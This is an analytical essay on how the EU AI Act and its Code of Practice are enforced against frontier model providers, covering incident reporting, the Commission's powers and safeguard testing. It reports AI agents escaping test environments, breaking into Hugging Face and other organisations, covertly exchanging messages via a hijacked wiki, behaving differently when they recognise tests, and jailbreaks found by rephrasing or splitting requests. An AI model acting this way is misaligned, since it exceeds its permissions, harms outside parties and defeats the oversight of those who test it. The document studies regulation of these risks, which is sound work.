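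The standard for safeguards themselves is looser, since "appropriate" can mean best practice if that is enough to control the risk. Best practice depends on what a handful of competing companies accept, so it will not cover a problem that all of them neglect. However, a provider could not rely on best practice alone, because a measure that does not work would be unsuitable even if everyone used it.

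Neither definition mentions cost. The preamble allows simpler ways of complying for small and medium-sized companies, but proportionality otherwise depends on the risk. A large provider would therefore find little support in the Code for arguing that a necessary safeguard was too expensive.

### Model reports and incident reports

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must normally send the AI Office a model report. The report describes the model, the risks the signatory identified, the results of its evaluations and the safeguards it adopted. It must also explain why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office can therefore compare the reasoning with later events, and the signatory must update the report if it has grounds to believe that the reasoning no longer holds.

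Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find anyone qualified despite a proper search. The European Commission was still working out who counts as qualified and independent in June, when its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the question. Until it settles this, a provider and the AI Office could disagree about whether a test was independent.

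The signatory must report a serious incident to the AI Office by a deadline that depends on the harm. The deadlines in the table come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
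| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the provider is doing in response. The provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and describe related patterns such as near misses. The provider keeps its records for at least five years.

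According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The report could still become evidence, because a provider that explains why its safeguards failed gives the AI Office a good starting point for an investigation.

### What signing the Code proves

In 2025 the Commission and the member states, through the AI Board, judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

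A provider that signs the Code has only promised to follow it. To rely on the Code, the provider has to carry out its measures, many of which require it to show that a safeguard is "appropriate". The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models that it would focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so they at least know which documents it will ask for.

A provider that does not sign the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. In the guidelines, the Commission suggested that such providers compare their measures with the Code's and explain the differences. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission is thus likely to assess even Meta's measures against the Code, though Meta could argue that a voluntary text cannot add to what Article 55 requires.

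If the EU publishes a harmonised standard for these models, following it will be safer for providers than following the Code, because the standard will give them a presumption of conformity on the points it covers and the Code does not.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Only the Commission may enforce the duties on model providers, but under Article 88 a national authority that needs help with a case about an AI product can ask the Commission to use its powers.

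The AI Office normally begins by asking for documents. If they do not establish whether the provider complies, it may evaluate the model, according to the text in RGPD's *Article 92*. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the tests. Before asking for access to the model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards, according to the provision reproduced by DATUREX.

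An evaluation can show how a model behaves now, but it is less useful for finding out whether a company properly contained an earlier version several months ago. The AI Office needs logs, internal messages and test plans for that, so it will rely more on requests for information.

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out what the Commission can request from a provider once it has found a problem. It can ask for:

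- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

A provider that ignores such a request can be fined, so these are closer to orders than the word "request" suggests.

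The list does not include a general power to request compliance with Article 55. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation of the model before it can tell a provider to improve its mitigation, even if the provider's own documents already show that the mitigation is poor. It can fine the provider for breaching Article 55 without an evaluation and, on the wording of the provision, can also restrict the model without one. Oddly, the mildest remedy requires the most technical work. A provider may offer improvements during a structured dialogue to avoid a worse outcome, and the Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter.

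### Requests for information to AI companies

The Commission first used these powers to request information from AI companies. Nemko Digital stresses that these requests were not findings of a breach. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

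By then the Commission was also looking into two cases. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same summer, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

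OpenAI had already published evidence that the Commission could use to argue that the company knew its containment was failing and had time to act. In an August technical report, OpenAI said an internal team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from the test environment. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

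On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings or found that either company had broken the law.

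### Whether the Act covers internal testing

Any case will probably begin with a dispute over whether the AI Act applied to the tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

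Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks these provisions settle the question. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that he told Euronews the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during a test. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer has put into service. The definitions support him, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face.

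The Commission takes a broader view. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act but does not show that the law allows it to. The definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the EU market, but the duties in Article 55 depend on whether the company is a provider of a model that the Act covers. The Commission has several better arguments in the Act's text, though each has a weakness.

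Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. The duty would make less sense if it ignored everything before release. A company could answer that "development" refers only to the development of models that later reach the market, because a model that never does falls outside the Act's definition.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data. This describes a planned trial better than an accident in which an agent breaks into another company's systems, even though the break-in happens in the real world.

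A recital of the AI Act exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the obligations for such models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also excludes these models from the exemption. The Commission's *General FAQ* goes further and counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as those that are essential for a service to customers or that affect people's rights in the EU. However, the recital repeats the Act's exclusion for research before a model reaches the market.

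In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that a model's life cycle begins with its main training run and includes the provider's later development of it. If an unreleased model came from the same training run as one already on sale, the Commission could treat them as the same model. This would depend on technical facts that neither company has fully disclosed, and the guidelines do not bind judges.

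The answer may therefore differ from one model to another. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI's agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. The exclusion offers OpenAI little protection for any model already on the EU market at the time of the test, but much more for a model it never released. OpenAI has said that such a model was chiefly responsible.

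The Commission might avoid part of this dispute by examining the companies' wider risk management. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a risk assessment failure during internal research. Both companies have models on the market and have promised in the Code to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release. The AI Office could ask whether the companies' frameworks dealt properly with the risk that an agent would escape, and what the companies changed afterwards. But the Code cannot extend the scope of the Act, so the Commission would still have to connect any failure to a model the Act covers.

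Timing is another difficulty, because both companies disclosed their incidents before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. Article 55 already applied in July, so the conduct may have been unlawful, but a company could argue that it cannot be given a penalty that was not in force at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on weaknesses that continued after 2 August.

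Both sides also have practical arguments. Developers discover that a model is dangerous by testing it, and a company that fears a fine for what it finds might test less. But Arnold and Llerena expect the most capable models to be used inside AI companies first, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. If the exclusion covers everything before release, the Commission could not act on such a model until it was on sale, however much damage it had caused. A narrow reading that protects contained tests but not harm to outsiders would address both concerns, but EU lawmakers did not write the exclusion that way.

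### Whether the incidents were reportable

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report, but that similar incidents in future might not be reportable.

The uncertainty comes partly from the definition. According to DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

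- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A break-in at a technology company is not clearly on this list unless it seriously harms property or the intruder reaches personal data. The definition also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models. The Code is clearer because its five-day deadline expressly covers cyberattacks, and OpenAI signed the Code. A recital also supports reporting, because it refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. But a company could again argue that the Act does not cover a model it has never released. OpenAI's decision to report does not settle whether reporting was required, because a cautious company may report an incident without accepting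 that it had to.

Two other incidents at OpenAI were less serious and are harder to classify. In one, its agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. In the other, in May, they used RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed this. Outside researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

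Press accounts of the wiki case conflict. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing, while Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both accounts seem to rely on the same remarks, in which Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. One outlet may have misunderstood which incident he meant.

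OpenAI would have a reasonable case for not reporting the wiki. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, and the Code sets no deadline for reporting a model that behaves in a way its developer did not intend. The case for reporting is that such behaviour may be an early sign of something worse. Under the Code, near misses are useful background to a serious incident, but do not themselves call for a report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly, since the company reported only the gravest of the known incidents.

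American state laws have a similar gap. Arnold and Llerena examined the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois and found it unclear whether even the Hugging Face breach was covered, because most of the reportable categories require physical injury or very large losses. They propose that companies report anything that would change the authorities' understanding of the risk, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard, whether or not anyone has been harmed. This rule would fit the wiki case well, but it would also produce many more reports, and someone would have to decide which unexpected events matter.

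A wider duty would still depend on the company noticing the incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, revealed the wiki and RubyGems cases. In September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unintended behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. The Commission said it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models.

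## Where frontier AI resembles the earlier cases and where it differs

The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic began with security incidents, as most of the older cases did. The table compares the main cases. Times run from when the company discovered the incident or, if there was no incident, from when the case opened.

| Case | What opened it | Main evidence | What failed | Time to decision | Result |
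|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian tax agency | Data leak | Regulator's inquiry after the leak | Measures | Under 2 months | €2.6 million; court withdrew the fine because time had run out |
| British Airways | Data theft | Its own policy; published guidance | Measures | 2 years 1 month | £20 million |
| Marriott | Data theft | Published guidance; gaps in monitoring | Measures | 2 years 1 month | £18.4 million |
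| Capita | Data theft | Test reports; an alert left for 58 hours | Measures | 2 years 7 months | £14 million, settled |
| Meta: twelve breaches | Company's reports | Missing records | Documentation | 3 years 3 months | €17 million |
| Meta: scraped profiles | Press reports | Design of its search tools | Measures (design) | 3 years 3 months | €265 million |
| Meta: passwords | Company's discovery | Missing filter; its own policy | Measures and documentation | 5 years 8 months | €91 million |
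| Meta: access tokens | Attack | Design of the feature | Measures (design) and documentation | 6 years 2 months | €251 million |
| Free and Free Mobile | Data theft | Weak login; failed detection | Measures | 1 year 3 months | €42 million |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data breach | Company's answers; no age checks | Mainly legal basis and transparency | 1 year 8 months | €15 million, annulled |
| Replika | Concern about children | Checks that users could evade | Measures and legal basis | 2 years 2 months | €5 million |
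| Temu | Consumer complaint | Its risk report; test purchases | Assessment | 1 year 7 months | €200 million, under appeal |
| AliExpress | Commission's supervision | Its own controls; Commission tests | Assessment and measures | 2 years 4 months | €550 million |
| TikTok: addictive design | Commission's supervision | Usage data; weak screen-time tools | Assessment and measures, provisionally | Open | Preliminary findings |
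| OpenAI and Anthropic | Escaped AI agents | Replies to information requests | Undecided | Open | No formal proceedings by 6 December 2026 |

Ten of the 13 completed cases began with an incident, and the median time to a decision was 26 months. Authorities often relied on a company's own policies, test results or risk reports. Frontier AI providers write similar documents, so the Commission can check whether a provider did what it promised. It is harder to judge a provider that followed its own safety framework if the framework may have been too weak.

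### Whether AI safeguards have a settled state of the art

The measures missing in the earlier cases were mostly familiar ones, such as multi-factor authentication. AI experts largely agree on which kinds of safeguards are useful, but they know much less about how well those safeguards work.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 possible measures. At least 91% thought each measure was technically feasible. Depending on the type of risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. For filtering prompts and outputs, the range was 51% to 84%. These figures are opinions rather than test results, and the researchers assumed that companies would carry out the measures well under competent regulators. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in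 industry.

More recent reports are cautious about how well safeguards work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on safeguards succeeded less often than before but still at a relatively high rate. Users could sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declined to name an ideal combination of safeguards against biological misuse because researchers are still working out how to measure the safeguards' resilience. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work.

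Some of these gaps exist because scientists have no consensus, and others because companies fall short of an accepted practice, a distinction drawn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The distinction is useful in law because a company that ignores an accepted practice is in much the same position as British Airways.

The best evidence that some AI safeguards have become accepted practice comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it describes sending several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable ways around a model's safeguards that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one:

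- **Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol:** more than $14,000, since FAR.AI found none
- **Gemini 3.1 Pro:** less than $300
- **Grok 4.5:** $58 for a method that worked in every field tested, or $24 for hacking alone

FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use, so a provider that falls below it would struggle to argue that better protection was unavailable. Meta was in a similar position over its missing password filter. The two stronger models suggest roughly what the EDPB would call the state of the art.

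FAR.AI tested only resistance to misuse, not whether a developer can contain an AI agent during a test. It also found that skilled attackers could discover many more jailbreaks in some models, and nobody has established that $14,000 is enough to deter a well-funded terrorist group. So there is a plausible minimum for defences against known jailbreaks, but no agreed level at which they become adequate.

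### Testing a model like a product

To check Temu's risk assessment, the Commission had testers buy chargers and baby toys. It could similarly have testers send dangerous requests to a chatbot, as FAR.AI did. The UK government's AI Security Institute also ran its own tests of leading models and found, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that safeguards were improving but still vulnerable.

A charger works the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI models are increasingly likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it. The results also depend on the testers' instructions, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. Finding no dangerous behaviour is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

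Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If testers send a model 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests and it refuses them all, they can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%. If users send a million such requests a year, nearly 3,000 could still succeed. Real attackers also keep trying until they find wording that works, whereas the test requests were chosen at random.

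Outsiders may also struggle to interpret a developer's own results. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that public benchmarks usually come with sample questions, but that developers disclose too little about their other biological tests for readers to know what the scores mean. GovAI notes that a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers, so a single test may not be enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that rigorous outside assessment requires deep access to non-public information. The Commission can demand such access under the AI Act, though a mystery shopper does not need it.

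EU law limits how much testing the Commission can require. A test must be suitable for its purpose, no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not excessive for what it reveals. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, draw on workshops that the AI Office held on this question. They compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software:

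| Test | What the model has to do | Burden | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after being shown the relevant code | Low | Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger |
| BountyBench | Carry out a range of tasks in conditions closer to a security expert's work | Higher, because testers must set up several systems | How far the model gets and where it fails |
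| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws | Apparently the highest | The most statistically reliable picture of the three |

A regulator could start with the cheapest test and require a more demanding one only if the result suggested danger. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no settled way to decide when a test is proportionate.

The Commission can therefore test a chatbot's resistance to known kinds of misuse almost as directly as it tested Temu's toys. Testing how an AI agent behaves when it detects no monitoring is much harder, and the Commission would also need the developer's internal records.

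### Rare and very severe harms

Data protection authorities have seen many data thefts caused by weak logins, and can use that experience to judge the next company's security. Regulators cannot use trial and error to learn which safeguards would prevent an AI-assisted pandemic, because repeated failures would do too much harm.

The lack of past cases also makes it hard to compare costs and benefits. Suppose misuse of a model could cause €1 trillion of harm, and a safeguard costing €20 million a year would remove the risk. If the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is €100 million a year and the safeguard is clearly worthwhile, but if the chance is 1 in a million, the expected harm is only €1 million a year, less than the safeguard costs. The insurance broker in the earlier example could check its estimates against other companies' breaches, but an AI developer has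 no comparable record for judging which probability is right.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its later guidelines contain a specific method for calculating risk. Bengio and colleagues write that developers' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit numerical limit on risk. The Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

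But authorities do not always have to wait for an accident. The judges in the Kalkar case accepted a general safety standard for a reactor still under construction, and the Commission fined Temu without identifying an injured customer. In 2025, several AI developers also strengthened their safeguards before any disaster had occurred, because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold. Mougan and colleagues add that the precautionary principle, which is binding in EU administrative law, supports further testing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

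Near misses can provide some of the missing experience. The Next Web reported that one incident in July 2026 involved two of the four systemic risks named in the Commission's guidance. The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel in October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how far humans can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Developers and regulators can learn a lot from such incidents about containing agents, but very little about preventing biological weapons. For risks of that kind, the Commission has to rely on tests and the quality of the provider's reasoning.

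### The AI Office's staff and expertise

In 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

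According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the AI Office's safety unit and its regulation and compliance unit had 71 staff in total when enforcement began. The Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, for a total of around 111. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, considers the office badly under-resourced and cites Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He notes that the Commission's Digital Services Act team started with more people and years of experience in competition cases. The AI Office has gained responsibility for many AI products as well as the models behind them.

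The EU AI Office has had difficulty recruiting senior specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had not yet found a head for the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, as chief scientific adviser.

The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, whose specialities include model evaluation and cyberattacks. They can advise on methods, but they are not full-time investigators. Christoph thinks very few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models.

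How much technical expertise a regulator needs depends on the case. Investigators need little knowledge of machine learning to ask why a company let a test continue after an alarm. Regulators can also hire outside testers, as the Commission did for Temu's products. A dispute over whether a new training method makes a model safe would require far more expertise, and the provider would probably have many more specialists than the AI Office. Central enforcement at least means that 27 national authorities don't have to compete for the same experts.

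### Systemic risk in the two laws

The Temu and AliExpress decisions apply the Digital Services Act's (DSA) idea of systemic risk, which differs from the AI Act's. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) explains that the DSA lists categories of harm without defining systemic risk. The DSA mainly addresses harm that spreads among a platform's users, while the AI Act focuses on harm that passes from a model into the products built on it.

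The AI Act also requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues think this most likely means that the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in older ones. If a new model helps amateur hackers no more than a two-year-old model did, its provider could argue that this help is not a systemic risk, however much damage the hackers cause. AliExpress had no equivalent defence, because unsafe toys on its marketplace are no less of a systemic risk when older marketplaces also have them.

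Hacker and colleagues would stop tying a model's classification to the most advanced models, because a model could lose it when better ones appear, even though the model has become no safer. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a specialised biology model, does not seem to qualify for this classification under the current rules. Its developer would then have no duty under Article 55 to restrict access, even if the model made biological weapons easier to develop.

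The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a company builds a model into a very large platform or search engine. Under a recital in the AI Act, a company that meets its Digital Services Act duties is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this presumption works only if the company assesses the model and the platform together, since a recommender system can spread a model's harmful output to millions of people.

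The older decisions are a better guide to how a company should assess risk than to which risks it should assess. The Commission criticised Temu for relying on general information about its industry and AliExpress for relying on a single flattering metric. Either criticism would apply equally to an AI provider's model report with the same flaw.

Other scholars doubt that systemic risk is a workable legal concept, and Hacker and colleagues summarise several objections. An open-ended list of risks invites political pressure and bargaining between regulators and companies. Experts from different disciplines can describe the same risk in incompatible ways, and the law provides no principled basis for choosing between their descriptions. Some critics also warn of "risk theatre", in which companies produce impressive assessments that give only an appearance of control.

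Some evidence supports that last concern. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites Ebers, who argues that providers under the AI Act largely certify themselves. The Temu fine shows that the Commission is at least willing to scrutinize a company's own assessment.

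### General principles or more specific rules

Supporters of more specific rules want to make providers' safeguards comparable. GovAI proposes that developers report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each type of biological risk. Developers would also report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, because a model that refused every biology question would be safe but useless to a medical researcher. GovAI suggests combining these results into "safeguard levels" based on which kinds of attacker a product can withstand, with stricter requirements as models become more capable. FAR.AI says governments could require companies to meet its minimum standard before selling AI to public bodies.

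Mougan and colleagues make the best case for keeping the legal duty general. How realistic or rigorous a test must be depends on the model, so they want regulators to decide case by case with help from scientists. A fixed test loses its value once most models score nearly full marks, and a requirement that is reasonable for a large company could overwhelm a small one. Several of the paper's authors work for the AI Office, which would keep more discretion under this approach, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The Frontier Model Forum similarly points out that the right safeguards depend on the model and how its developer releases it.

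The two sides are partly answering different questions, so they disagree less than it might seem. Hacker and colleagues accept fixed thresholds, such as computing power or company size, for deciding which models the law covers, but want the risks defined more broadly. GovAI's proposals mostly concern what developers should measure and report, while Mougan and colleagues discuss how much testing a regulator may demand.

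Fixed reporting rules seem easier to justify at present than a fixed list of safeguards. They would let the Commission compare providers without assuming that today's best filter will still work next year. The NIS2 rule on regular password changes shows how quickly a detailed technical requirement can look outdated. But developers can train their models to do well on a shared benchmark without making them safer in other respects, so regulators would need to keep some test questions secret and replace them regularly.
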